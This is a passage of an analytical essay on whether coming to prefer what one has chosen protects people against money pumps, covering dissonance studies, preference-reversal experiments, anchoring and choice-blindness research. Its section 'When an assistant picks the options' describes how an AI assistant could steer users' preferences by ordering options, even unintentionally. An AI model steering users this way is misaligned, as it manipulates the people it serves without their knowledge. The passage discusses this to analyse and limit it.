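If that reply is right, resistance to exploitation is unlikely to be the function of the change in preference. An agent can need protection as much after an arbitrary choice as after a wise one, but Cushman's mechanism should have the least effect after an arbitrary choice. At best, protection would be a side effect when good habits or instincts had guided the choice. Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg, in another commentary on the article, doubt that people have such guidance for many of life's big decisions. People choose an education, a pension plan or a spouse too rarely to learn much from the results,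 and the same is probably true of jobs.

Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Rationalization is irrational and self-serving, but useful*, replies that dissonance reduction protects people's self-image and does nothing to improve their knowledge. People want to see themselves as good, competent and stable, and they revise their attitudes when the evidence suggests otherwise. On this view, the spreading of alternatives comes from people's need to explain away signs that they chose badly. The benefit is that they stay motivated, whereas a fully accurate view of themselves might leave them depressed.

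Quilty-Dunn cites a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had just eaten cashews. Eating beef gives no evidence about the minds of cows, so it is hard to see what useful information these people could have drawn from their behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, people who chose to give someone electric shocks came to like that person less, but not if their self-esteem had just been lowered.

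Resistance to exploitation fits this account better, though it is still a side effect. Someone who swaps jobs and then accepts less money to swap back looks neither competent nor stable. If Ines doesn't want to see herself that way, she has a reason to refuse the second swap. But if she has already accepted it, she will want to find a reason it was worth $500 a year, for the same motive.

In his response, Cushman accepts that people often rationalise in the self-serving way that Quilty-Dunn describes. But he thinks they also rationalise in a way that improves their reasoning, and that laboratory experiments tend to miss this because psychologists usually give people choices from which there is nothing to learn. That may be true, but it leaves his theory with little evidence. Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle point out that if he is right, people who rationalise their actions more should make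 better plans. They found surprisingly little evidence in his article about when such benefits appear.

Two other commentaries on Cushman come closer to giving the change a protective function. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argue that conflicting thoughts make it hard to carry out a plan, so reducing the conflict helps people follow through. A mechanism that evolved to stop people dithering might also stop some money pumps. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka suggest that rationalising makes people more predictable, and therefore more attractive as partners. An employer, for instance, might prefer a nurse who doesn't reconsider her job every time a recruiter calls. On either account, the mechanism could have evolved even if nobody had ever lost anything to a money pump.

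### Children, monkeys and bears

If this tendency evolved long ago, other animals might share it. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) tested capuchin monkeys in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, along with the four-year-olds whose choices Chen and Risen later re-examined. According to The Psychologist, six monkeys chose between M&M's of different colours that they seemed to like equally. After rejecting a colour, a monkey tended to reject it again in favour of a new one. Egan and colleagues took this as a hint that people and other species share some of the mechanisms behind dissonance reduction.

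Chen and Risen's objection to the results for children applies equally to the monkeys. Egan and colleagues included a comparison in which the children and monkeys took no part in the first choice, and the preference for the new item disappeared. But we would also expect this if nobody's preferences had changed, because only an item that the child or monkey rejected itself is likely to be one it liked less.

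Egan, Bloom and Santos (2009), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, avoided the problem by having children and capuchins choose blind. They again reported that choosing had affected their subjects' preferences. If so, refinement can't be the whole explanation, because the monkeys had nothing to compare while they were choosing. The result would also be hard for Quilty-Dunn to explain because, as the philosopher Peter Railton notes in his commentary on Cushman, improving one's self-image seems to require concepts and language that probably came late in evolution.

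West, Jett and colleagues (2010), in *The Phylogenetic Roots of Cognitive Dissonance*, tried the original 2007 design on a wider range of animals: seven monkeys of African and Asian species, three chimpanzees, six parrots and four black bears. In their comparison trials, one of the first two foods was out of the animal's reach. These trials have the same weakness as the earlier comparison, since an animal may like the food it can't reach just as much as the other. There were also too few animals to establish much about any one species.

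Ten years later, Lee and Daunizeau still considered it unresolved whether other animals reduce dissonance. They argued that if doing so were useful, it would undoubtedly have appeared in many species. That claim is too strong, because the tendency could be useful and still have evolved only in humans. And even if every species showed it, we would know only that it was old, not what it was for.

To test whether coming to prefer what one has chosen protects against exploitation, researchers would need to measure how strongly each person or animal revises its preferences after choosing, then offer them all the same series of trades and see whether those that revise more lose less. Nobody appears to have done this.

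## Which money pumps does the revision stop?

Which money pumps the revision stops depends on how far it spreads beyond the choice that caused it. Someone who picks coffee with three lumps of sugar over coffee with one may become surer of only that comparison, which makes a circle of preferences easier to exploit. Or she may come to like three-lump coffee more and one-lump coffee less, whatever she compares them with. That can break the circle, but only if the change is large.

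In pairwise revision, choosing X over Y strengthens the preference for X over Y and leaves every other preference alone. In item revision, X rises by a fixed amount against every other option and Y falls by the same amount. Sourings and sweetenings move with the original, so someone who goes off the hospital job also goes off the hospital job at $500 less. Under item revision,

strength of X over Y now = original strength + total shift in X − total shift in Y.

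The experiments on post-choice revision mostly measured ratings and rankings, not dollars, so these two forms and the numbers below are only illustrations. Item revision fits the experiments better, because the free-choice ratings and the food-choice model both give each item its own value.

### Around the circle

The coffee drinker in *Money-Pump Arguments* prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Suppose each of these preferences is worth $1 to her, and she judges each offer without considering what might come next. She has a cup with one lump. A barista offers to swap it for a cup with three, then the three for two, and then the two for one, at 10 cents a swap. If her preferences stay fixed, she accepts every offer and loses 30 cents each time she goes through the cycle.

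Pairwise revision makes this worse. She always swaps for the option she already prefers, so each choice only strengthens the preference that the barista is exploiting. If each choice adds 30 cents to the preference behind it, each of her three preferences is worth $4 after ten laps, and the barista can charge nearly that much for a swap.

Item revision works against him because each cup becomes harder to give up once she has chosen it, and the cup she started with has lost some of its appeal by the time he offers it again. The table shows how strongly she prefers the new cup at each swap. She accepts if the figure is above the 10-cent price.

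| Swap | No revision | Shift of 30 cents | Shift of 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lump for three | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Three lumps for two | $1.00 | $0.70 | $0.50 |
| Two lumps for one | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.00 |

With a shift of 30 cents, she accepts all three swaps. By the end of the lap she has chosen each cup once and rejected each cup once, so the shifts cancel. She has her old cup and her old preferences, but 30 cents less. The barista can repeat the lap for as long as she can pay.

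With a shift of 50 cents, she refuses the third swap. Refusing also counts as choosing two lumps over one, so her value for two lumps rises by another 50 cents and her value for one falls by another 50 cents. She now prefers two lumps to three by $2, three to one by $2, and two to one by $1, so her preferences no longer form a circle. She has paid 20 cents to move from one lump to two, although at the start she would have paid up to $1 to move the other way.

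At a price of 10 cents, the third swap fails once the shift reaches 45 cents. If the shift is 50 cents or more, the barista can't set any price low enough for the swap to succeed. The fall in the value of the one-lump cup and the rise in the value of the two-lump cup must together make up nearly the whole $1, so the spreading of alternatives from a single choice must be about as large as the preference it must overturn. An effect as modest as the one in the pooled experiments could overturn a slight preference but probably not a firm one.

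Even a shift of 50 cents is barely enough, because she will accept the barista's third offer if the shift has faded by more than a tenth by then. She also loses more money in longer circles. In a circle of ten cups, only the last swap is affected by both shifts, so she would pay nine times and lose 90 cents before she refused.

### When neither job is better

Ines's preferences are incomplete rather than cyclic like the coffee drinker's. Suppose an agency placed her at the hospital, so no choice of her own has changed her preferences yet. Suppose also that she prefers one employer to the other only when it is ahead by more than the equivalent of $4,000 a year. Otherwise, she could accept or refuse a swap. The recruiter offers her two swaps, first to the clinic and then back to the hospital at $500 less. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump.

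Pairwise revision, taken literally, doesn't protect her. When she takes the clinic job, she comes to prefer it to the hospital job at full pay, but this doesn't change how she compares it with the hospital job at lower pay, which the recruiter is about to offer. She would have to work out for herself that if she prefers the clinic job to the hospital job at full pay, she should also prefer it to the hospital job at lower pay.

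Item revision lowers both hospital contracts by the same amount. If the clinic rises by $1,500 and the hospital falls by $1,500, the clinic is $3,000 ahead of the hospital at full pay and $3,500 ahead of the hospital at $500 less. Both leads are still within her gap, so she may accept the pay cut. If each job moves by $2,500 instead, the clinic's lead over the worse contract is $5,500, which exceeds the gap, and she refuses. Revision stops the pump only if the two shifts and the pay cut together exceed the gap. The memory rule would also make her refuse, without changing any preference.

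The smaller shift still helps if the recruiter keeps calling. Suppose Ines says yes half the time whenever she has no preference, and the recruiter charges a one-off fee of $500 each time she returns to the hospital, instead of the pay cut. Without revision, she pays about one fee for every four calls for as long as he calls. With a shift of $1,500, her gap closes once she has chosen one employer two more times than the other, because that employer is then $6,000 ahead. This takes four calls on average, by which time she has paid an average of $375. Ines chooses more or less at random, so one employer eventually gets far enough ahead to close the gap, whereas the coffee drinker's shifts cancelled because her preferences took her round the whole circle each time.

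The same process can cost her a raise. In a single-sweetening case, the recruiter offers her the clinic job, and if she takes it, he offers her the hospital job back at $500 more. If she turns down the clinic, she stays at the hospital without the raise. Revision can't prevent that, because it begins only after she has turned the clinic down, and it then makes her more content with the job she kept.

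If she takes the clinic job, a shift of $2,500 puts it $4,500 ahead of the hospital with the raise, so she refuses to go back. Without revision, and saying yes half the time, she would have had a one in four chance of getting the raise, and revision reduces that chance to zero. This isn't a clear loss, because by her original preferences the clinic is no worse than the hospital with the raise. But with or without revision, she has a one in two chance of staying at the hospital on her old pay, which is the only result clearly worse than another she could have had.

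### Seeing the offers coming

So far, the coffee drinker and Ines have responded to each offer without considering later ones. With foresight, the coffee drinker could avoid the barista's original scheme without any revision, just as the candidate could have avoided the dean's. She would pay 10 cents for three lumps and then stop trading.

If she also revises her preferences, she has to predict the revisions as well as the offers. With a shift of 30 cents, she still ends up with three lumps. A shift of 50 cents harms her. She foresees that if she accepts three lumps, she will swap them for two and then refuse to swap the two for one. Since she likes two lumps less than the one she already has, she refuses the first offer and pays nothing. Nobody has exploited her, but without the revision she would have had three lumps for 10 cents, which is 90 cents better by her original preferences. With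 a shift of 90 cents or more, she would keep the three lumps once she had them, so foresight would again lead her to buy them.

Gustafsson looks for pumps that work against an agent with foresight. In one, the trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. An agent that works backwards from the last offer will accept the first and end up paying. But this prediction depends on the agent still trusting its own rationality after making an irrational choice, and Gustafsson thinks rationality can't require that. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem by having the agent pay at the start.

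Here the barista makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the coffee drinker accepts one. He first offers to let her keep her one-lump cup for 10 cents. If she refuses, he offers to swap it for a two-lump cup at no charge. If she refuses that, he offers to swap it for a three-lump cup, also at no charge. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps her one-lump cup for free.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take three lumps because she prefers three to one. She would therefore accept the second offer, because refusing it would leave her with three lumps and she prefers two. This means that refusing the first offer would leave her with two lumps. She would rather have one lump and 10 cents less, so she pays for the cup she already holds.

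She pays before making any choice that could change her preferences, and the barista makes no more offers afterwards, so revision can help only if she expects it. If she refused the two-lump cup, she would come to like her own one-lump cup more. With a shift of 50 cents, her preference for three lumps over one would fall from $1 to 50 cents. She would still take the three lumps at the end, and the rest of her reasoning would not change. With a shift of more than $1, she would keep the one-lump cup, and knowing that, she would refuse all three offers and pay nothing. The Upfront pump can therefore fail, but only against an agent that knows its preferences would shift by more than their original strength.

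The loss can be large. Gustafsson shows that if the agent's preferences stay the same when a small bonus, such as a penny, is added to everything on offer, the trader can lengthen the series until the first payment exceeds $1 million. A revising agent might escape this longer version more easily. It would foresee many refusals, and if each one made it value the cup in its hand slightly more, it might eventually prefer that cup to all the others.

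### What has Ines turned down?

Foresight also lets Ines avoid the recruiter's two swaps. If she takes the clinic job, she may later accept the hospital job at $500 less, since she has no preference that rules it out. Taking the clinic job can't lead to anything she prefers to her current job, and it could lead to something worse, so Gustafsson argues that she should turn it down. He reasons that if she made both swaps, she would have no cause to regret the second, since she didn't prefer the clinic job to what she got for it. Her mistake would be the first swap. He holds that a choice can't become a mistake because of what happens later, so taking the clinic job is a mistake even if she would have stayed there.

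With a shift of $2,500, Ines can be less cautious. She knows that once she has chosen the clinic she won't go back for less money, so she can take the job safely. Revision gives her more freedom here but no extra protection, because caution had already protected her.

Gustafsson then turns this caution against her in what he calls the Precaution Money Pump. Ines is at the hospital on full pay. The recruiter makes up to four offers, in this order, and stops as soon as she accepts one:

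1. the hospital job at $500 less
2. the hospital job at $1,000 less
3. the clinic job at full pay
4. the clinic job at $500 less

If she refuses all four, she keeps the hospital job at full pay.

She again works backwards. At the fourth offer, she could go either way. At the third, being cautious, she takes the clinic job at full pay, because refusing might leave her with the same job at lower pay and couldn't lead to anything she prefers. So if she refuses the second offer, she will end up at the clinic at full pay. She has no preference between that and the hospital at $1,000 less, so she could go either way at the second offer too. At the first offer, refusing might cost her $1,000 a year and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the hospital at $500 less. She therefore accepts the $500 pay cut, although she could have kept her full pay by refusing all four offers.

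Now suppose she revises her preferences by item, with a shift of $2,500, and knows that she does. Whether the pump still works depends on what she counts as chosen and what as rejected when she says no.

| What a refusal does | What she expects to do later | Does she accept the first pay cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the job she has and lowers the job on offer | Refuse the fourth offer | No |
| Nothing, because only an accepted offer changes her preferences | Go either way at the fourth offer | Yes |
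| Raises the job she expects to end up with and lowers the job on offer | Refuse the second offer and accept the third | She could go either way |

In the top row, refusing the clinic job at the third offer means choosing the hospital over it. By the time the recruiter offers the clinic at $500 less, the hospital is $5,500 ahead, so she refuses and keeps her full pay. She therefore no longer has reason to be cautious at the earlier offers. Refusing a pay cut at the hospital changes nothing, because the revision raises both hospital contracts by the same amount. With a shift of $1,500, the hospital would be only $3,500 ahead, and the pump would work.

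In the middle row, she reaches every offer with her original preferences, so Gustafsson's argument applies unchanged.

The bottom row describes someone who refuses the hospital at lower pay because she means to go to the clinic. After refusing, she values the clinic $6,000 more than the hospital at $1,000 less pay. She would then refuse the second offer and take the third. At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between the hospital at $500 less and the clinic at full pay. She has no preference between those, so her preferences allow her to take the pay cut but don't require it.

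Free-choice experiments can't show which row is right. Participants choose between two things they don't yet have, so rejecting one always means taking the other. Someone who turns down a swap keeps what she had, and may not feel that she has chosen anything.

### Pumping people in the laboratory

Laboratory money pumps exploit an inconsistency called preference reversal. The experimenter shows people two gambles that pay about the same on average. The safe bet offers a good chance of a small prize, and the long shot offers a small chance of a large one. Many people would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

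*The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) reports that in a 1971 experiment by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, the prices people put on two bets contradicted their choice between them in 473 of 1,038 comparisons (45.6%). In 441 of those cases, they chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher. In later studies that closely followed the same design, the rate of contradictions ranged from 22% to 54%.

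The inconsistency lets an experimenter sell someone the long shot at the high price they put on it, swap it for the safe bet they would rather play, and buy the safe bet back at the lower price they put on that. Lichtenstein talked a student through such a deal in an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed. His long shot, Bet A, gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. His safe bet, Bet B, gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. On average, Bet A is worth about 385 points and Bet B about 386. On three occasions he chose Bet B and priced it at 400 points, but he priced Bet A at 500, 650 and 550.

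Lichtenstein had him pay 550 points for Bet A, trade it for Bet B, and sell her Bet B for 401. He was 149 points down after one round, and he saw at once that he was losing money. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent and said he might change something. But to escape the pump he would have had to price Bet A at 399 or less, and he didn't think it was worth so little. He also said he wouldn't be happier playing Bet A than Bet B. He still hadn't decided what to change when the interview ended.

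Item revision should have helped this student before the interview began. Each time he chose Bet B over Bet A, Bet A should have become less attractive to him, and a lower price for it would have ended the inconsistency. Yet his last price for Bet A was higher than his first. He is only one person, and his price for Bet B couldn't rise because he had already named the most it could pay. Still, choosing Bet B three times didn't protect him, and neither did going through one round of a money pump that he understood.

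Economists later ran such pumps as experiments. *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) was an early paper to combine reversals with arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) summarises the experiment in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990). When people's choices and prices conflicted, the experimenters made them carry out a cycle of trades that lost them money. People then repeated the same tasks, losing money again for every reversal, and quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided exploitation on new pairs of gambles afterwards.

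Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson carried over to situations without a pump. According to Loomes and colleagues, people who had learned from the pump were also more consistent about hypothetical gambles in which the prize was an experience of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. They mainly changed by putting lower prices on the long shots.

### Had they chosen, or had they lost money?

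We would expect item revision to lower the prices these people put on long shots, since they had been choosing safe bets over them. But we would also expect lower prices from people who had just lost money by paying too much for a long shot, so we can't infer the cause from the direction of the change.

The spread of the lesson to new gambles is more informative. Item revision changes how someone feels about the things they chose and rejected, and about better and worse versions of those things. It gives them no reason to price an unfamiliar gamble about a grizzly bear differently. A general lesson, such as being wary of overpricing long shots, would easily explain the spread. Item revision could explain it too if we also assumed that rejecting one long shot makes people like all long shots less, but then each reversal should help make the next one less likely, with or without a pump.

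Preference reversals don't seem to disappear through market experience alone. Loomes and colleagues had people trade in repeated markets where nobody exploited their inconsistencies. The gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decline. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found a more encouraging result in repeated auctions, where reversals became less lopsided and somewhat less frequent. But sellers' asking prices followed earlier market prices, so people may have been copying the market. Copying would lower the prices of long shots in particular, because it is less obvious what a long shot is worth.

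Understanding how a money pump works may be enough to make people stop, even if they haven't lost money. Loomes and colleagues mention the "sobering effect" of a clear loss within minutes of the mistake, but they also describe a 2007 experiment by Cherry and Shogren that taught people about money pumps using hypothetical examples. The same improvements followed, though no one had lost anything. Afterwards, people who had met a pump, real or hypothetical, also tended to put lower prices on unlikely prizes in tasks unrelated to reversals. The student who talked to Lichtenstein is a partial exception, since he understood the pump and still wouldn't commit to a new price.

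Some reversals may not reflect circular preferences. Berg and colleagues tested whether people might have stable preferences but make random errors when they choose and when they name prices. This explanation fails badly for hypothetical gambles, because random errors can't explain why nearly all the reversals go the same way. It generally fits the results when people play the gambles for money and do best by answering honestly, even though reversals are only slightly rarer (36.2% of comparisons, against 40.9% for hypothetical gambles). If many reversals in paid experiments are random errors, a money pump may reduce them mainly by making people more careful, and those people would have no circular preference to revise.

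Ines would protect herself by refusing to trade, but in all of these experiments the experimenters compelled people to trade whenever their answers conflicted. *realworld examples of moneypumping*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead on why we never hear of people falling victim to money pumps outside the laboratory. Perhaps nobody offers them the necessary trades, but he thinks it more plausible that people don't act on their preferences as inflexibly as the argument assumes.

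Loomes and colleagues suggest a simpler defence. Open money pumping is rare in ordinary life outside confidence tricks, and people probably avoid those by following rules of thumb, such as ignoring offers that arrive by e-mail or at the door. A nurse who never takes recruiters' calls is safe from this pump, whether or not she has made up her mind about the clinic.

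## Can a trader profit from the revision itself?

A recruiter who knows that Ines comes to prefer whatever job she takes can exploit the habit. He can lead her through swaps that are each slightly bad for her, arrange what she chooses first, or mislead her about what she chose. Revising her preferences may stop some money pumps, but it gives her little protection from these schemes and makes some of them work better.

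### Losses that fade from view

Suppose again that an agency placed Ines at the hospital, and that she prefers one job to another only when she considers it better by more than the equivalent of $4,000 a year. This time, she considers the hospital $2,500 a year better than the clinic, and the clinic $2,500 a year better than a care home. She therefore has no preference between the hospital and the clinic, or between the clinic and the care home. But she prefers the hospital to the care home, because she considers it $5,000 a year better.

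The recruiter, who earns a fee for each post he fills, offers her the clinic job and then the care home job. The table shows what each job is worth to her, compared with the hospital at the start, if she revises her preferences by item with a shift of $1,000.

| | Hospital | Clinic | Care home | Hospital's lead over her current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $0 | -$2,500 | -$5,000 | |
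| After she takes the clinic job | -$1,000 | -$1,500 | -$5,000 | $500 |
| After she takes the care home job | -$1,000 | -$2,500 | -$4,000 | $3,000 |

She may accept both offers, because neither new job is ever more than $4,000 behind the one she has. By her original preferences, she ends up in a worse job than she started with. If her preferences had stayed fixed, she would now want the hospital job back. But the hospital's lead has shrunk to $3,000, so she has no preference between the two jobs and no sign that she has lost out.

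The revision doesn't cause these swaps, since she might have made both with fixed preferences. A shift of more than $1,500 would even have stopped the second, by putting the clinic more than $4,000 ahead of the care home. With a shift of less than $500, she would still see at the end that the hospital was better. Shifts between $500 and $1,500 are dangerous because she would still make the second swap but would no longer see that the hospital was better. Foresight would help her, as it did with the recruiter's earlier swaps.

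### Arranging the first choice

A trader can also profit by deciding what someone chooses first. Suppose a website sells two coffee subscriptions, a house blend and a rival, for $15 a month each. A customer values each at $20 a month. The website ticks the box for the house blend by default, and she leaves it ticked.

With a shift of $3, the house blend is now worth $23 a month to her and the rival $17. The rival still costs $15, so switching would leave her $2 better off than buying nothing. She will therefore renew the house blend at any price below $21. Before her first order, she would have chosen the rival if the house blend had cost even a cent more than it.

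The best-known evidence that people build consistent preferences on an arbitrary starting point comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked the students whether they would buy each product for the dollar amount given by the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay for it. The students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

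Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one, so they seemed to know which product in each pair was better without knowing what either was worth.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might accept any price from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one. If she happens to agree to $25 for the ordinary wine, she then has to value the better one at more than $25. A person who remembered all her choices and accepted that preferences shouldn't be circular would never contradict herself. The dean's scheme wouldn't work on her, but she could still pay far more for a keyboard because of her social security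 number.

### Who benefits from an arbitrary start?

Shoppers might take a price as a clue to quality, so most of the other experiments used something people could sample first. The researchers played a 30-second high-pitched scream to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked some whether they would listen again for a payment of 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then gave the lowest payment they would accept for each of nine screams of different lengths.

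People who had started with 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had started with 10 cents. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer, and their prices did not converge over nine rounds. Each time, the computer drew a price at random, and people heard the sound and got paid only if that price was above their own. Those who had started with 50 cents therefore heard fewer sounds and earned $1.53 on average, compared with $2.16 for the other group.

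The order of the offers mattered too. In an experiment with longer sounds, people wanted $5.16 to hear ten minutes of noise if the researchers asked about that first, but $7.15 if they had already priced two shorter sounds. Someone hiring listeners for ten minutes would save money by making that offer first.

In another experiment, 53 students bid against each other in small groups. The three lowest bidders had to listen to the sound, and each received the fourth-lowest bid as payment. Before bidding, everyone in a group had considered listening for the same arbitrary price, either 10 cents or $1. The 10-cent groups earned an average of 8 cents a sound, and the $1 groups earned 59 cents. Competition brought the bids within each group closer together but did not close the gap between the two sets of groups.

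In that auction, a buyer who opened with the low figure would have paid about a seventh as much. An opening figure taken from a social security number favours no one in particular, but an employer would open low and a shop would open high. People carry the opening figure into later decisions, so their consistency benefits whoever chose it. A seller can also exploit the fact that people react mainly to changes they notice. Ariely and colleagues quote the economist John Rae, who wrote in 1834 that a sudden tax on a wine might stop people buying it, but a tax that began small and grew slowly might not. By the same reasoning, the coffee website should approach $21 in small steps.

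A preference that starts arbitrarily need not leave anyone unhappy. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005) retells the scene from Mark Twain's novel in which Tom presents the chore of whitewashing a fence as a rare treat, and his friends pay to take a turn and enjoy it. In three studies, Ariely and colleagues found that people sometimes couldn't tell whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it. If Tom's friends had no view of whitewashing beforehand, they didn't act against any preference by paying, though Tom still decided who would pay whom.

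Making beliefs consistent can also make them less accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) adjusted a language model's probabilities so that nobody could exploit contradictions between them. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% when the adjustment reconciled a statement with its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% when it made two wordings of the same claim agree. The model had been close to guessing, and making its guesses agree did not improve them.

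### How well does the evidence hold up?

The experiments test post-choice revision only indirectly, because Ariely and colleagues varied the first price and left people free to accept or reject it. The researchers think the first decision has the lasting effect, but the number alone might have the same effect. People shown high and low numbers also ranked the sound similarly against other annoyances, such as missing a bus. The effect is therefore narrower than item revision, which would change how the sound compared with everything else.

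Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Another team reported failing to replicate the experiment with unpleasant sounds, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the team's results were entirely consistent with the original.

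Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, repeated the shopping experiment. Students with the highest starting numbers would pay 1.26 to 1.81 times as much as those with the lowest, compared with 2.16 to 3.46 times for the same kinds of product in the original. When they pooled five studies, including the original, they found a correlation of 0.27 between the starting number and what people would pay. The effect seems real on average, but a trader shouldn't expect it to triple what people will pay.

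### Telling people what they chose

If people come to prefer what they believe they chose, a trader may not need to influence the choice itself. Suppose a saver picks pension fund A on a website because its fees are $200 a year lower than fund B's and she sees no other difference between them. The confirmation page lists B as her choice. If believing this raises B's value to her by $150 and lowers A's by $150, she now puts B $100 ahead. She keeps B and pays an extra $200 a year. With fixed preferences, she would have compared the funds again and asked for A.

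The website has to act before she revises her preferences in favour of A. After that, A would be $500 ahead, and one false report would only reduce its lead to $200.

The card trick with photographs of faces suggests that such reports can change what people choose, since people often went on to choose a face they had first rejected. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes similar results with hypothetical gambles. In one, people chose between a 45% chance of losing £100 and a certain loss of £50. The researchers later showed them their choices, with some reversed, and asked them to confirm or reject each one. Very few people noticed the reversals, and when they chose again, their attitudes to risk had shifted towards the false answers. However, nobody had money at stake, and the British lottery experiment found no effect of real choices when people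 were paid.

The researchers also tried this with political opinions, a few weeks before Sweden's 2010 election. They stopped people in the street and asked them which of the two main coalitions they meant to vote for and to mark their views on twelve campaign issues. A researcher secretly replaced the answers with a set favouring the other coalition, then asked people to explain some of the new answers. People noticed only 20% of the altered answers and often argued for positions they had just rejected.

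After seeing a total score that favoured the other side, 10% of the participants switched their voting intention from one coalition to the other, and another 22% went from firm support to undecided. The researchers asked about voting intentions in the same conversation, so the changes may not have lasted until election day. But unlike a price for hearing a scream, these were opinions that people had held before the experiment.

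### Can people guard against it?

One reply is that prices can adjust for a known bias. Suppose two coffee sellers each expect to charge a new customer an extra $6 a month for a year. Either could afford to offer her up to $72 to place her first order, and competition should push their offers towards that figure. She would then receive upfront most of what she would later overpay. She could also refuse to order until the seller fixed the renewal price.

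This works when sellers compete for the first choice and the customer can compare their offers. It fails when one website controls which box is ticked, because the sellers will then pay the website to tick theirs instead of paying the customer. The auctions for unpleasant sounds also show that an arbitrary price can persist despite competition when everyone started from the same number.

People might instead protect themselves by discounting a starting point they know is arbitrary. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to set a price for a bottle of wine. Participants said whether they would sell the bottle at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ioannidis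 and colleagues also pooled earlier studies and found no effect when people could plainly see that the number was random, though there were few such studies. They concluded that people go wrong by believing that an arbitrary number is informative.

Yoon and colleagues' results fit this less well. Some of their students drew a numbered card instead of using their social security number, and the effect was about as strong. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that the instructions didn't rule out a link between the card and the true price. A much larger review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results from many kinds of judgments. It found a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the numbers were random, when people had incentives, or when researchers had tried to correct the bias.

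So people can apparently resist an arbitrary starting point when they recognise it as arbitrary, but a shop has no reason to reveal that to its customers. General precautions may not be enough. Yoon and colleagues asked some students to recall what they had paid for similar products, and this made no clear difference. Students who did better on a test of reflective thinking weren't clearly less susceptible either.

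False reports are harder to guard against, because the victim doesn't know anything has happened. Even the Swedes who spotted an altered answer almost always assumed they had misread the question. A written record would have helped them, and it would help Ines too. If she had noted what she thought of all three jobs before the first swap, she could see that she was now $5,000 a year worse off. But she would have to trust the note over her new preferences.

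### When an assistant picks the options

An AI assistant that books hotels or compares pension funds decides which options its user sees and in what order. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that such systems inevitably help shape what people want. They cite research suggesting that choices change preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain. An assistant could therefore steer a user without lying, by putting one option first whenever the user has no strong view. It might do this even if nobody intended it to, because a user who comes to like what it offers will seem well served.

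Kanwal and Tran support their argument with research on other technologies. For example, in a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, changing what appeared in people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. Kanwal and Tran do not report an experiment in which an assistant's menu led people to choose something and then prefer it, so this route remains plausible but untested.

They propose limiting how far a system may move its users' preferences. Designers would compare the preferences they expect users to have at each time t with those they would expect under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the difference, the system must satisfy two conditions:

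Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B over the whole period.

δ is the largest difference allowed at any one time, and B is the total allowed. In the coffee example, the ticked box puts the house blend $6 ahead. Without the ticked box, customers would pick at random and their revisions would average zero, so the difference is $6 every month, or $72 over a year. A monthly δ of $10 would permit this, but a yearly B of $50 would not, because B limits steady influence that looks harmless in any one month.

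Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits or the baseline, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe preferences directly. The choice of baseline could decide the result. If designers compared the assistant with a website that already ticked the same box, the difference would be zero, and the assistant could go on steering people towards the house blend.

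## Can an agent be as safe without changing its preferences?

Ines could refuse the recruiter's worse contract without coming to like the clinic any better. She only needs a policy for the choices that her preferences leave open. *Choices without preferences*, a 2025 article in *Psychological Review*, divides the theory of rational choice into a part about what an agent prefers and a part, which it calls implementation theory, about how to choose when an agent's preferences don't settle the choice. Post-choice revision changes the preferences, but several economists and philosophers have tried to get the same protection by changing only the implementation.

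### Staying put

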